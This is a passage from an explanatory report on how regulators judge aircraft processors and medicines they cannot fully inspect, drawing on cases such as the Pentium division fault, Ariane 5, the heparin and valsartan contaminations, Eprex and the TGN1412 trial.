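Most aircraft computers run on processors that chip makers developed for cars, telephone networks or other large markets. The FAA allows these chips in level A systems, although it acknowledges that the buyer usually can't get the design data and that nobody has shown that the chip maker worked as rigorously as aviation safety requires. It also says that completely verifying a complex commercial chip is impractical and that the chip's possible failures are hard to identify.

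The processor is the best example in aviation of a regulator accepting a part it cannot see into. Its circuit design is dispensable by the removal test, since the applicant never had it. But the chip maker's engineers do have it, and much of what the FAA asks for is meant to get the relevant parts of their knowledge.

The applicant must obtain the chip's manuals, notices of changes and errata, which are the maker's lists of known faults. It must work out which faults matter for its use and how to avoid them, and it must define and verify the functions it uses. At levels A and B it must also consider how mature the chip is, show that unused functions can't disturb the ones it uses, and protect critical settings against accidental changes.

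A fault in Intel's Pentium processor shows why errata matter. In 1994 a mathematics professor found that the processor gave slightly wrong answers to certain divisions. Intel estimated that the fault affected about one in nine billion random divisions, so ordinary testing could easily miss it. Intel had found the fault some months earlier but had not told its customers.

The rest of the aircraft has to provide protection against faults that nobody has found. The applicant must identify how the functions it uses could fail, including failures that could affect several chips at once, and pass this to the engineers responsible for the safety assessment. Each of the Boeing 777's three primary flight computers contains three different processors, from AMD, Intel and Motorola, so that a design fault in one type shouldn't disable them all. The aircraft's designers could plan for such a fault without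 knowing what it would be, but they had to know what a wrong output could do to the aircraft and how the other processors would stop it.

### Credit for a good record

A chip that millions of people have used is less likely to have undiscovered faults. The FAA accepts this argument, but only for a chip whose maker records its faults and tells users about them. For circuit designs that a manufacturer buys and builds into its own chip, the FAA asks for service data from the same kind of use. If the data are insufficient, the manufacturer has to supplement them with its own development work. For software tools that turn a design into a physical chip, a good history of use can support the case for relying on the tool but can't replace an assessment of it.

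Hardware from an earlier certified aircraft can also lose its credit. The manufacturer has to reassess it if anyone has modified it, if it will do a different job, if its failure would now be more serious, or if the design environment has changed.

DO-178C also lets an applicant claim some certification credit for a program's service history. The applicant must show that it knew which version was running, that users reported problems reliably, and that the program either stayed stable or changed only in ways that did not undermine the record. The program's earlier operating environment must resemble the new one, and the length of service and the number of errors must support the claim.

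The first Ariane 5 flight shows why a part's surroundings matter. The rocket's guidance software came partly from Ariane 4, where it had worked well. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed much faster, and about 37 seconds after ignition in June 1996, a number grew too large for the space the program reserved for it and the guidance computer failed. The backup, running the same software, had already failed in the same way. Engineers would have had to know about that limit inside the program to predict that the Ariane 4 record no longer applied.

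Even a perfectly relevant record is too short for the most critical systems, which would need about three billion hours without a failure.

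## Medicines: knowing what is made and how

The chemistry, manufacturing and controls (CMC) part of a medicine's application describes exactly what the medicine is and how the factory makes it. This section uses valsartan, a common blood-pressure tablet, as its example because one major supplier's CMC work was found in 2018 to have missed a carcinogen.

### The file for a simple tablet

Chemists first prove the structure of the active molecule by cross-checking the results of several methods. Mass spectrometry measures the molecule's mass, and nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) shows how its atoms are connected. Valsartan has two mirror-image forms. Only one is the drug, and the official US standard allows at most 1% of the other.

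The company then describes the route of synthesis, the chemical steps that turn the starting materials into the pure substance. One common route is to start from the amino acid valine, add a pair of carbon rings and a short fatty chain, and build a tetrazole (a ring with four nitrogen atoms) near the end. Reviewers need to know the route so they can tell which impurities to look for, since each step can leave behind unused ingredients, solvent, traces of metal or by-products.

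Under international guidelines, for most drugs taken at up to two grams a day, the company is expected to report any impurity that makes up more than 0.05% of the active substance. Above about 0.10% it has to identify the impurity, and above about 0.15% it has to show that the amount is safe.

Every batch of tablets must also pass a list of tests called the specification. A simplified version for valsartan, with illustrative limits, might look like this:

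| Test | Limit | Problem it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Infrared spectrum matches a reference sample | The wrong drug |
| Content | 95–105% of the amount on the label | Tablets that are too weak or too strong |
| Uniformity | Little difference between tablets | Poor mixing |
| Dissolution | At least 80% dissolves in 30 minutes | Tablets that pass through the body partly undissolved |
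| Impurities | At most 0.2% of any one | Known by-products, or decay in storage |

The company has to validate each test method, for example by showing that the method can tell valsartan apart from the expected impurities. To find out how long the tablets last, it also stores batches in climate chambers, typically for at least a year at 25°C and six months at 40°C before it applies. Finally, it has to show that the factory can consistently make the same tablet, which is called process validation.

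### "Cannot be tested into products"

EMA's *ICH guideline Q8 (R2) on pharmaceutical development* (2017) says that quality "cannot be tested into products" and should be built in by design. It is the European edition of a guideline from ICH, the body in which drug regulators and companies agree on common technical rules. By quality it means a medicine's suitability for its intended use, including its identity, strength and purity. The sentence comes from a passage on designing a product and a process that perform consistently. People who argue that testing is never enough like to quote it, but it has no bearing on whether clinical trials can show that a drug works.

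The guideline also allows more reliance on testing than the quotation suggests. It describes a minimal approach in which the company develops the product largely by trial and error, keeps the manufacturing process fixed, and controls quality mainly by testing the intermediate materials and the finished product. Companies that understand their process better can get more freedom to adjust it and may do less final testing. But even the minimal approach requires the company to identify which features of the ingredients, process and packaging are critical to quality.

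The FDA's guidance *Process Validation* (2011) is firmer, stating that quality "cannot be adequately assured merely by in-process and finished-product inspection or testing". It expects manufacturers to understand where variation comes from and how it affects the product. They should design the process, show that the actual factory can run it reproducibly, and keep monitoring it for as long as they make the drug. The details are recommendations, but process validation itself is a legal requirement. Under US law, a drug is adulterated if its maker doesn't follow good manufacturing practice, even if nobody has found a defect in the drug itself.

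This is partly because most tests destroy the sample, so the manufacturer can test only a small part of each batch. As the earlier example of 20 sterile vials showed, a small sample easily misses contamination that affects 1% of the batch. Another reason is that past good batches are weak evidence about future ones unless someone knows what kept them good. Yang's *Process Validation* describes the older practice of treating a process as validated after three good commercial-scale batches in a row. By the formula for failure-free trials, three successes show with 95% confidence only that no more than about 63% of future batches would fail.

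Clinical trials depend on this work too, because patients will take tablets from different batches than the trial volunteers did. Under the ICH guideline, the company should therefore identify the batches used in the main trials, state their size and where they were made, and explain any significant difference between the process used to make them and the commercial process.

### Critical quality attributes and design space

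A critical quality attribute is a property that must stay within limits for the medicine to have the intended quality. Dissolution is one for most tablets. If too little of the drug dissolves, the patient absorbs less than the labeled dose, even though the tablet contains the full amount.

A design space is the set of ingredient properties and process settings that the company has shown will keep attributes such as dissolution within their limits. The guideline gives the example of a tablet that should be more than 80% dissolved. Two factors in granulation, the step that binds powder into grains, affect the result, and the guideline calls them parameters 1 and 2. If parameter 1 is 46, parameter 2 can be anywhere from 0 to 1.5. If parameter 2 is 0.8, parameter 1 can be anywhere from 43 to 54.

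The safe range of one parameter therefore depends on the other, and a company that varied them one at a time could miss this. For simplicity, a company may claim only a smaller region, with parameter 1 between 44 and 53 and parameter 2 between 0 and 1.1. A batch made at 53.5 and 0.8 would still dissolve well enough, but it would be outside the region the regulator approved. The company can adjust the parameters freely within that region, but going outside it counts as a change and normally requires a new regulatory procedure.

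This requires only modest understanding. The company can fit a curve to its experiments without a theory of why some grains dissolve faster, and it doesn't have to find where the process fails. But it must choose the right attributes, because a design space protects only the ones somebody thought to include.

### Heparin: an adulterant that passed the tests

Heparin prevents blood clots during dialysis and heart surgery. Manufacturers extract it from pig intestines as a mixture of sugar chains of different lengths. In 2007 the official US standard relied heavily on a functional test, which measured how well a sample kept animal plasma from clotting.

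Around the start of 2008, a children's hospital in St. Louis noticed that dialysis patients were having sudden reactions such as facial swelling and low blood pressure. Investigators traced the reactions to heparin sold by Baxter, which began a recall in January. By mid-April the FDA had received reports of 81 deaths since the start of 2007 among patients who had such symptoms after receiving heparin, but it could not tell how many of the deaths the drug had caused.

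The suspect heparin lots had passed the standard tests. Chemists found the contaminant with NMR, which showed a signal that pure heparin doesn't produce, and with capillary electrophoresis, which separates molecules by charge and size. It was oversulfated chondroitin sulfate. Someone had added sulfate groups to ordinary chondroitin sulfate, a cheap substance from animal cartilage, and the result slowed clotting much as heparin does. It made up roughly 30% of some lots. In patients, it also triggered the release of bradykinin, which widens blood vessels and can make blood pressure collapse.

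This form of chondroitin does not occur in nature. It cost far less than heparin, and disease among Chinese pigs had made heparin's raw material scarce. Investigators therefore suspected fraud, but nobody has publicly established who added it.

The clotting test measured the effect doctors use heparin for, and the adulterant passed because it had the same effect. Running the same test on more samples would not have caught it. Chemists needed a test that distinguished heparin's structure from that of other substances with the same effect. The US standard soon added NMR and electrophoresis tests. The FDA had also never inspected the Chinese plant that supplied Baxter's active ingredient, because it had confused the plant with one that had a similar name.

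### Valsartan: a change that created a carcinogen

After a medicine is approved, the company can't freely change it or how it is made. In the United States, the company needs FDA approval before making a major change, such as a new synthesis that could introduce different impurities. For a moderate change, it notifies the FDA and can go ahead either at once or after 30 days. It lists minor changes in an annual report. The European Union also sorts changes by risk.

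Zhejiang Huahai Pharmaceutical, a Chinese company that supplied valsartan's active substance to many tablet makers, changed the tetrazole step around 2012 to get a better yield. The new process used sodium azide in a solvent called dimethylformamide. Leftover azide is toxic, so the company destroyed it with sodium nitrite and acid, which together form nitrous acid. But dimethylformamide can contain or break down into a little dimethylamine, which reacts with nitrous acid:

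(CH₃)₂NH + HNO₂ → (CH₃)₂N–NO + H₂O

The product is N-nitrosodimethylamine (NDMA), which causes cancer in animals and probably in humans. Chemists had known about this type of reaction for more than a century, and each reagent was in the process for a good reason. The FDA later acknowledged that neither regulators nor the industry had fully understood how NDMA could form in this process.

The usual purity test was unlikely to reveal the NDMA. The FDA found about 16 micrograms of it in some of the 320-milligram tablets, or 0.005%, which is a tenth of the level at which a company has to report an ordinary impurity in the active substance. Because of the cancer risk, the FDA applied a much stricter limit to NDMA of 0.096 micrograms a day, and these tablets contained more than 150 times that amount. In June 2018 a customer asked Huahai about an unexplained peak in a test for leftover solvents,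 and the peak turned out to be NDMA. Recalls began in Europe and the United States the following month.

The FDA estimated that if 8,000 people took the highest dose of valsartan from the affected batches every day for four years, there would be one extra case of cancer over their lifetimes. About 3,200 of them would be expected to get cancer anyway, so no realistic clinical trial could have detected the difference. A Danish study of about 5,000 valsartan users found no clear increase in cancer after a median of 4.6 years. That makes a large short-term effect unlikely, but it can't rule out one as small as the FDA's estimate.

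For valsartan, unlike heparin, knowledge of the process could have prevented the contamination. A chemist who listed everything in the reaction vessel and asked what each pair of substances might form could have predicted NDMA before anyone made a tablet. Regulators later asked manufacturers to review their products for nitrosamines, the family of compounds that includes NDMA. Companies are still catching up. Missing or inadequate nitrosamine data accounted for 56% of the major deficiencies in how applicants handled critical quality attributes in fiscal year 2023, according to *Common Quality Major Deficiencies in ANDAs* (Yuan, 2025), an FDA scientist's presentation on generic drugs.

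### Biological medicines and the Eprex cases

A valsartan molecule has 61 atoms, while a therapeutic antibody has around 20,000. Living cells make the antibody and attach sugar chains that vary from one molecule to the next, so even a good batch is a mixture. A small shift in temperature or nutrients can change the mixture in ways that are hard to measure, which is why manufacturers used to say that "the process is the product." Better laboratory methods have made this less true, and companies can now copy some biological medicines without access to the original process.

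The FDA expects manufacturers to control the production process more closely when they can learn less by examining the product. Its 2011 guidance calls for special attention to operating limits and monitoring during production when a product "cannot be highly characterized", or when manufacturers cannot readily measure an attribute such as the removal of viruses.

A company that moves production of an antibody to a larger tank has to show that the product before and after the change is comparable, under the guideline ICH Q5E, completed in 2004. The two versions have to be highly similar, though not necessarily identical, and the company must know enough about any differences to conclude that they won't make the medicine less safe or effective. It starts by comparing structure, purity and biological activity in the laboratory. If these comparisons leave doubts, it may need studies in animals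 or patients.

Comparability also matters before the first approval, because companies often change the process between the trials and the launch. The FDA initially turned down Eli Lilly's eczema antibody lebrikizumab partly because it was concerned that the commercial material might not be comparable enough to the trial material to produce the same clinical results, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *FDA’s CRLs reveal 74% of applications rejected for quality, manufacturing issues* (2025).

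The best-known failure involved Eprex, a version of the hormone erythropoietin that Johnson & Johnson sold outside the United States. The hormone stimulates bone marrow to make red blood cells, and many patients with kidney disease need it as a drug. Until 1998, Eprex contained albumin from human blood to keep the hormone stable. European regulators worried that albumin might transmit the human form of mad cow disease, so the company replaced it with polysorbate 80, a detergent-like additive.

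Some patients then developed antibodies that attacked both the drug and their own erythropoietin. Their bone marrow almost stopped making red cells, a condition called pure red-cell aplasia, and they needed regular transfusions. By April 2004, doctors had reported 175 such cases with Eprex and 16 with two competing products. For Eprex without albumin, the estimated rate was 18 cases per 100,000 patient-years. By the 3/n rule, a trial would have needed about 17,000 patient-years without a case to rule out a rate that high.

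The cause is still disputed. One explanation is that polysorbate 80 drew chemicals out of the rubber stoppers in the syringes, and these provoked the immune system. Other possible causes are clumps of protein and poor storage. The company switched to coated stoppers, and regulators told doctors to inject the drug into kidney patients' veins instead of under the skin. New cases fell sharply, but several things changed at around the same time, so the fall doesn't show which explanation is right.

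The manufacturer had changed an inactive ingredient but not the hormone, so comparing the hormone before and after would probably have shown no problem. Reviewers now look closely at how a medicine interacts with its container. Yuan reports that 20% of major deficiencies in the finished product for generics concerned substances that could leach from the packaging or equipment. The FDA initially rejected Gilead's HIV drug lenacapavir because its alkaline solution might be incompatible with the glass vials, after glass particles had turned up in clinical trial batches.

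### How often quality problems block approval

When the FDA turns down an application, it sends the company a complete response letter that lists the deficiencies. These letters show how much approval depends in practice on the chemistry, manufacturing, and controls (CMC) part of the application.

*Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval* (Sacks, Shamsuddin and Yasinskaya, 2014) examined 302 applications for new drugs from 2000 to 2012, half of which failed at the first attempt. In 23 cases the FDA was satisfied with safety and efficacy but still refused approval, and in 19 of these the reasons included deficiencies in chemistry, manufacturing and controls (CMC). Some drugs didn't dissolve properly, and others had incomplete stability data or too much endotoxin, a bacterial poison. These 19 cases are close to real-life removal tests. They make up only about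 6% of the applications, but the study left out biological medicines and did not count drugs with both CMC and clinical problems.

More recent figures are much higher. In July 2025 the FDA published 202 documents containing rejection letters from 2020 to 2024, and Pharma Manufacturing found quality or manufacturing problems in 150 of them, or 74%. PRV Watch's *CRL Dashboard* (2025) counted 284 individual rejection letters in the same release, of which 58% cited a facility inspection, 43% product quality and 28% clinical evidence.

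These percentages probably overstate how often quality is the obstacle. RAPS, an association for regulatory professionals, points out that every letter in that release was about a product the FDA later approved. A company can fix a factory more easily than a drug that doesn't work, so the sample favours manufacturing problems. The consultancy RSM (2026) has since reviewed more than 300 letters and found that the reasons differ notably between products that were later approved and those that haven't been. Among 219 products approved later, quality and CMC problems were the most common reason, accounting for 90 rejections. The median delay for products rejected mainly on those grounds was more than 21 months.

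An inspection can also fail for reasons unrelated to understanding the drug, such as dirty equipment or unreliable records at a contractor's plant. During the pandemic, some applications stalled because inspectors couldn't travel. The 43% for product quality is therefore a better measure of how often companies failed to show what their product was or that they could make it consistently.

Europe looks different. Pennings, Boruah and Zwiers (2026), in *Clinical evidence deficiencies drive CHMP negative opinions and pre-opinion withdrawals*, studied 47 applications that companies withdrew or the European Medicines Agency's committee refused between 2021 and 2025. CMC concerns appeared in 15 of the 31 withdrawals but only 4 of the 16 refusals. Every refusal involved clinical concerns, so CMC was never the only ground. The researchers, who work for a regulatory consultancy, suggest that companies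 with manufacturing problems often withdraw because they can't fix them within the time allowed. Companies that stay to the end have had more time to resolve such problems, so counting only refusals would understate how much CMC matters.

US law lets the FDA refuse a drug because the methods, facilities or controls used to make it are inadequate, whatever the trials have shown. In July 2026 PharmaVoice reported that the FDA had rejected Galderma's competitor to Botox for the second time. Both rejections were over manufacturing. The company said that none of the FDA's concerns were about safety or efficacy, and regulators in 33 other markets had already approved the drug.

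The CMC part does not have to include a design space or a theory of why the process works, and regulators can approve a biological medicine without a full description of every molecular variant in it. But the regulator has to know what the active substance is as far as current methods can show, how and where the company makes it, which impurities to expect, and how the company will keep later batches like those in the trials.

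Approval of a generic drug depends even more on product identity. The maker usually runs no trial of whether the drug works. The FDA relies on the original product's trials and on evidence that the copy contains the same active substance and delivers it to the blood in similar amounts and at a similar rate. If the applicant couldn't show that the active substance was the same, the original's trial results wouldn't apply to the copy, and the applicant would have no evidence of benefit to submit. More than 70% of the major deficiencies that Yuan reports from the first round of review were about quality.

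## Medicines: judging harm before the first human dose

A company that can make a drug to the same quality every time still needs permission to give it to people. In the United States it applies to the FDA, which has 30 days to stop the trial. The application must include data on what the drug does in the body and how it could cause harm. According to the FDA's *General Considerations for the Use of New Approach Methodologies in Drug Development* (2026), US law doesn't specify exactly which tests these data must come from, but most companies run a common set. The international standard is in EMA's *ICH guideline M3(R2) on non-clinical safety studies*. In simplified form, a company usually needs the following before a first trial:

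| Evidence | What the company does |
|---|---|
| Pharmacology | Finds out what the drug binds to and what effect this has in cells or animals |
| General toxicity | Doses two species, usually a rodent and a larger animal, for at least two weeks and as long as a short trial will last, then examines their organs |
| Safety pharmacology | Checks for effects on the heart, breathing and nervous system |
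| Genetic toxicity | Tests whether the drug damages DNA |
| Exposure | Measures drug levels in the animals' blood and compares how animal and human tissue break the drug down |

Studies of cancer and most studies of pregnancy come later, while human trials are under way.

The toxicity studies consist mainly of observation. Groups of animals receive no drug or a low, medium or high dose, and pathologists examine dozens of tissues under a microscope. If only the high-dose rats have dead liver cells, the company knows which organ is at risk and what dose rats tolerate, even if nobody can say why the cells died. Mechanistic toxicology is the search for that reason, which might be that rat livers turn the drug into a poison that human livers don't make.

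Some of these explanations have led to standard tests. The hay fever drug terfenadine occasionally caused fatal heart rhythms, which researchers traced to its effect on hERG, a channel that heart cells use to reset after each beat. Because of this finding, companies now routinely test new small-molecule drugs on the channel before human trials.

### The starting dose of TGN1412

The German company TeGenero developed the antibody TGN1412 to treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. It binds to CD28, a receptor on the immune system's T cells. A T cell normally also needs a signal from another receptor to become active, but TGN1412 could activate T cells through CD28 alone. In animals, it mainly caused regulatory T cells, which restrain the rest of the immune system, to multiply.

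TeGenero based its first human dose on the highest dose that had caused no observed harm in monkeys, 50 mg per kilogram of body weight. Small animals generally tolerate more drug per kilogram than people do, so toxicologists scale doses by body surface area. Multiplying the monkeys' dose by about 0.32 gives a human equivalent of 16 mg/kg, and the usual safety factor of ten reduces this to 1.6 mg/kg. TeGenero chose an even lower dose of 0.1 mg/kg, one five-hundredth of the monkeys' dose.

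After the trial, Sims, in *Calculation of the Minimum Anticipated Biological Effect Level (MABEL)*, worked out how many receptors that dose would occupy. A 70 kg man would receive 7 mg. In 2.5 litres of blood plasma, this gives an antibody concentration of 18.7 nanomolar (nM), against about 0.95 nM of CD28. The antibody's binding constant, K, is 1.88 nM, which is the concentration of unbound antibody at which half the receptors are occupied. In general,

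share of receptors occupied = unbound antibody ÷ (unbound antibody + K).

About 0.86 nM of the antibody binds, leaving 17.8 nM unbound. The supposedly cautious dose would occupy 17.8 ÷ (17.8 + 1.88), or about 90%, of the available receptors. At a hundredth of the dose, the same calculation gives about 6%.

Sims also used a laboratory experiment with the mouse antibody from which TeGenero had derived TGN1412. It made human T cells multiply at 0.1 micrograms per millilitre, a level that a dose of about 0.003 mg/kg would produce in a person's plasma. The methods give very different answers:

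| Basis | First dose, mg/kg |
|---|---|
| Monkey dose, scaled and divided by ten | 1.6 |
| Dose TeGenero chose | 0.1 |
| Lowest active concentration in human T cells | 0.003 |
| Less than 10% of receptors occupied | 0.001 |

The receptor calculation can't set a dose by itself, because the company also has to know what the antibody does after it binds. Sims considers 90% occupancy potentially acceptable for an antibody that blocks its receptor, but thinks less than 10% may be more appropriate for one that activates CD28. The laboratory estimate was also uncertain, because nobody knew whether TGN1412 was as potent as the mouse antibody. Even with a safe first dose, the trial would eventually have had to raise the dose into the active range.

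### The trial

On 13 March 2006, staff at a private trials unit on the grounds of Northwick Park Hospital in London gave TGN1412 to six healthy men and a placebo to two others, starting the infusions ten minutes apart. The doctors who took over the men's care described the reaction in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody TGN1412* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006). Within 90 minutes, all six men given the drug had a violent inflammatory reaction as their immune cells released cytokines, the proteins that coordinate inflammation. Within 16 hours they were critically ill, with failing lungs and kidneys and abnormal blood clotting. Their lymphocytes, the white blood cells that include T cells, had almost disappeared from their blood.

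All six men survived after 4 to 21 days in intensive care, but some had permanent injuries. *TGN1412* (Attarwala, 2010) reports that the first man already had symptoms when the last received his infusion. If the staff had dosed one man and waited a day, they would have spared the other five without knowing anything more about the drug.

### Why the monkeys had been safe

British regulators found no fault in how the antibody had been made. TeGenero knew what it was giving the volunteers but did not know how the antibody could harm them.

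TeGenero had chosen monkeys because TGN1412 bound to their CD28 about as well as to human CD28. Some scientists later suspected that the receptors differed. *Signaling Signatures and Functional Properties of Anti-Human CD28 Superagonistic Antibodies* reports a test of that idea based on CD28 gene sequences from 25 monkeys. The part of the receptor outside the cell was identical to the human one, and the antibody bound similarly to T cells from both species, but the monkey cells lacked the calcium response that accompanies activation.

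The most widely accepted explanation came in 2010 from Britain's National Institute for Biological Standards and Control. People have many effector memory T cells, which can release large amounts of cytokines quickly. In humans, many of these cells carry CD28, but in the monkeys they lose it as they mature. The antibody therefore had no target on the monkey cells most likely to cause the reaction. According to *Cancer immunotherapy trials*, scientists took six years to work out why the earlier studies had missed the danger.

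TGN1412's effect also depends on how the antibody is held in place. *Living in LALA land*, a 2024 review of antibody design, notes that activation also required other cells to grip the antibody's stem, and that researchers seem to have underestimated this. In laboratory tests, TGN1412 did little when it floated freely among human blood cells, but the cells released cytokines when researchers fixed it to a surface. Testing on human cells would therefore not have revealed the danger unless the experiment also reproduced the right conditions.

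There had been some warning signs. Attarwala reports that several cytokines rose moderately in the treated monkeys, and TeGenero had mentioned the possibility of a cytokine reaction in its brochure for investigators.

### How European guidance changed

The British government appointed an expert group led by the immunologist Gordon Duff. Applied Clinical Trials reported that the group recommended independent expert advice before regulators approve trials of high-risk substances, and better sharing of information about unpublished trials.

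In 2007 the European Medicines Agency (EMA) issued guidance on first human trials, asking companies to judge a drug's risk by how it acts, what its target does, and whether test animals respond to it as people would. For high-risk drugs, the agency recommends starting from the minimum anticipated biological effect level (MABEL), the lowest dose expected to have any effect in people. If different methods of calculating the starting dose give different results, the company should normally use the lowest. It should also leave time between dosing the first volunteers. The agency extended the guidance in 2017, after another disastrous trial in Rennes, France.

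An application to test a drug like TGN1412 would now be hard to complete without explaining how the drug acts, because both the risk assessment and the minimum anticipated biological effect level (MABEL) require that explanation. For a less risky drug, regulators can still rely mainly on animal results.

### Tumours that an explanation can discount

Regulators can also use an explanation to set aside a bad test result. Male rats make large amounts of a protein called alpha-2u-globulin. Some chemicals bind to it and make it build up in the kidneys, where it causes repeated damage that leads to tumours. People don't make this protein, so regulators don't treat these tumours as evidence of a human cancer risk.

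The heartburn and ulcer drug omeprazole is a more difficult case. Rats that took it for two years developed stomach carcinoids, a kind of tumour. The lowest dose tested was below the equivalent of a human dose, so the usual argument that people take far less of the drug was weak. Astra, the Swedish company developing omeprazole, suspended human trials in 1984 while researchers looked for the cause.

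Omeprazole stops the stomach from making acid. The stomach responds by releasing gastrin, a hormone that stimulates acid production. Gastrin also makes certain cells in the stomach lining multiply, and in rats some of these cells become tumours after two years of high gastrin levels. When researchers tested this explanation by removing the part of the stomach that produces most of the gastrin, omeprazole no longer made the cells multiply. Ranitidine, a different type of acid suppressant, had a similar effect when rats received enough of it. These results suggested that the tumours were caused by the lack of acid rather than by omeprazole directly damaging DNA.

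Gastrin rises much less in people at normal doses. The FDA approved omeprazole in 1989, at first mainly for short courses, and biopsies from more than 3,000 long-term users later found no carcinoids. But the tumours had some relevance to people, because patients with rare diseases that keep gastrin very high can develop them. Regulators could accept that the risk at human doses was low only because they knew which hormone to measure.

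### Replacing the two-year rat study

Since August 2022, the guideline ICH S1B(R1) has allowed a company to argue that a two-year rat cancer study would add nothing useful. The argument covers six subjects: the biology of the drug's target, the drug's effects on other targets, tissue changes seen in shorter studies, hormonal effects, DNA damage, and effects on the immune system. A company might have a strong case, for example, for an antiviral drug that acts only on a viral protein with no counterpart in mammals.

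The idea came from old data on 182 drugs. When a drug showed no suspicious tissue changes, hormonal effects or genetic toxicity, 82% of the two-year rat studies found no tumours, and experts doubted that the tumours in the other 18% mattered for people. Because it is easier to explain a result after seeing it, regulators also ran a prospective study.

Bourcier, McGovern and colleagues (2024), in *ICH S1 prospective evaluation study*, report the results. Companies submitted 49 assessments of drugs in development before the rat results were known, and 45 of these cases had complete data. Regulators judged each assessment without knowing the company or the drug, and later compared it with the rat study:

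| Regulators' prediction | Cases | Tumours in rats | No tumours | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer likely in people | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Uncertain, rat study needed | 18 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| Tumours likely in rats but not people | 12 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Tumours unlikely in rats or people | 12 | 1 | 9 | 2 |

Companies thought they could skip the rat study in 31 cases. At least one regulator agreed in 24 of those cases, but all the regulators agreed in only 12. Bourcier and colleagues consider those 12 rat studies avoidable, which is 27% of the 45.

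The predictions about rats were often wrong. Of the 12 drugs expected to cause tumours in rats but not in people, only four clearly caused them in rats. These mistakes matter less than they seem to, because the regulators had a reason to disregard any such tumours.

Case 122, a drug for heart disease, was a more serious miss. The company and the regulators expected no tumours, but rats developed uterine cancer at about twice the exposure planned for patients. An earlier six-month study had found enlarged uteruses, which Bourcier and colleagues now regard as a possible sign of hormonal disturbance that companies should investigate. Nobody has shown that the drug would cause this cancer in women. Still, one such surprise in 12 unanimous cases is statistically compatible with a true rate of about one in three, so the study provides stronger evidence that the method is workable than that it rarely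 fails.

### A limit for untested impurities

Some impurities damage DNA, and a company can't run a two-year cancer study on each one. The guideline ICH M7 sets a general limit of 1.5 micrograms a day for lifelong use. If the daily dose of the drug is 500 mg, the impurity can make up at most

0.0015 mg ÷ 500 mg = 0.000003, or 3 parts per million.

A drug taken at 50 mg a day could contain 30 parts per million of a mutagenic impurity. The limit is meant to keep the added lifetime risk of cancer to about 1 in 100,000. To set it, toxicologists took data on hundreds of known carcinogens, found the dose of each that gave half the animals tumours, and divided it by 50,000. This assumes that risk falls in proportion to dose. By the 3/n rule, checking that assumption for a single substance would take about 300,000 animals, all free of tumours, even if none of them got cancer for other reasons.

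The limit therefore depends on a general theory of how chemicals cause cancer. A company also has to know an impurity's structure to tell whether the limit applies. It can run the structure through two computer programs, one based on chemists' rules about which groups of atoms react with DNA and the other on statistical patterns in past tests. If neither program predicts a problem, the company can usually treat the impurity as ordinary without testing it on bacteria. The general limit is too lenient for a few families of very potent carcinogens, including the nitrosamines that contaminated valsartan.

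### Harm that nobody predicted

In 1993 fialuridine, an experimental drug for hepatitis B, killed five people in a US trial. Mice, rats, dogs, monkeys and woodchucks had tolerated doses a hundred times higher, according to Attarwala. An earlier trial that treated 43 patients for up to four weeks had not revealed the danger either. In the 13th week of the next trial, one patient's liver suddenly began to fail. Doctors stopped the drug for everyone, but seven patients developed severe liver damage, and the two who survived needed transplants.

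Fialuridine resembles a building block of DNA. Researchers later concluded that it had entered the DNA of mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, and gradually disabled them. Toxicologists hadn't expected this type of delayed damage. But when researchers gave infected woodchucks the drug for longer, the animals began to lose weight and show mitochondrial injury after about 12 weeks. A longer animal study might therefore have revealed the danger even if no one understood the mechanism.

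In January 2016, one volunteer in a drug trial in Rennes died and four others had neurological symptoms after repeated doses of BIA 10-2474, which blocks an enzyme called FAAH. Earlier groups had taken lower doses safely, and other companies had tested FAAH blockers in people without such injuries. The cause is still uncertain. Researchers found that BIA 10-2474 also blocks several other enzymes, but nobody has proved that this caused the damage. Knowing the drug's intended target did not help anyone foresee the harm, and may even have been reassuring.

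Animal tests aren't reliable either. The FDA's *Reducing Animal Testing in Nonclinical Studies* (2026) states that more than 90% of drugs that appear safe in animals never win approval, though this figure exaggerates the weakness of the safety tests because many of those drugs fail for lack of benefit. A survey of 12 drug companies, published in 2000, covered 150 drugs that had harmed people in trials. Animal studies had detected 71% of the types of harm. The survey didn't include drugs that were harmless to people, so it can't show how often animal tests give false alarms.

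Regulators also approve drugs that harm animals in ways nobody can explain. The epilepsy drug gabapentin gave male rats pancreatic tumours, but only at the highest dose tested, and the tumours did not spread or shorten the rats' lives. The FDA approved the drug in 1993, with a label describing the tumours' relevance to people as unclear. By the removal test, the FDA could decide without knowing how gabapentin caused the tumours. It would have found the decision much harder without knowing at what dose they appeared and how they behaved, because these facts allowed it to weigh a possible cancer risk against the benefit to people with epilepsy.

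### Fewer animals, more explanation

The FDA's *Roadmap to Reducing Animal Testing in Preclinical Safety Studies* (April 2025) set out a plan to replace animal studies step by step with computer models, tests on human cells and "organs-on-chips", small devices in which living cells imitate an organ. The FDA started with antibodies. Under draft guidance from December 2025, a company can often omit the six-month monkey study if it has a three-month study and a convincing assessment of the remaining risks.

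In September 2026, the FDA (2026) issued a rule changing references to "animal" tests in its regulations to "nonclinical" tests. The rule does not ban animal studies or lower the standard of evidence. In July, the House of Representatives had passed the *FDA Modernization Act 3.0* (2026), which would require the agency to make such a rule. Experts see early successes but expect difficulty scaling up new non-animal methods and getting other countries to accept them, according to RAPS's *Experts say FDA’s plan to reduce animal testing is already seeing success*.

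The replacements for animal studies mostly need more mechanistic knowledge than the studies themselves do. Dosing a whole animal and looking for damage is close to black-box testing, and it can reveal harm in an organ nobody was worried about. A chip with only liver cells can't show damage to the pancreas. Somebody needs a theory of what might go wrong to decide in advance which cells to include and what to measure.

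In its draft guidance of March 2026, the FDA recommends that developers explain how the biological mechanisms in a new test relate to what happens in patients. It also asks for evidence of performance, such as how many harmful drugs the test catches and how many harmless ones it wrongly flags. Where an established method exists, the new test should assess the risk at least as well. A test without full validation can still count as part of a larger body of evidence.

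The case of the antibody TGN1412 shows why it matters to understand how a drug causes harm. The FDA uses the case to argue that tests on human cells can predict some reactions better than animals can. But a paper the FDA cites on the case found that tests on whole blood predict this reaction poorly. Tests that fix the antibody to a surface, or add cells from blood vessel walls, predict it better. Researchers designed these tests by working out what the antibody needs to activate T cells.

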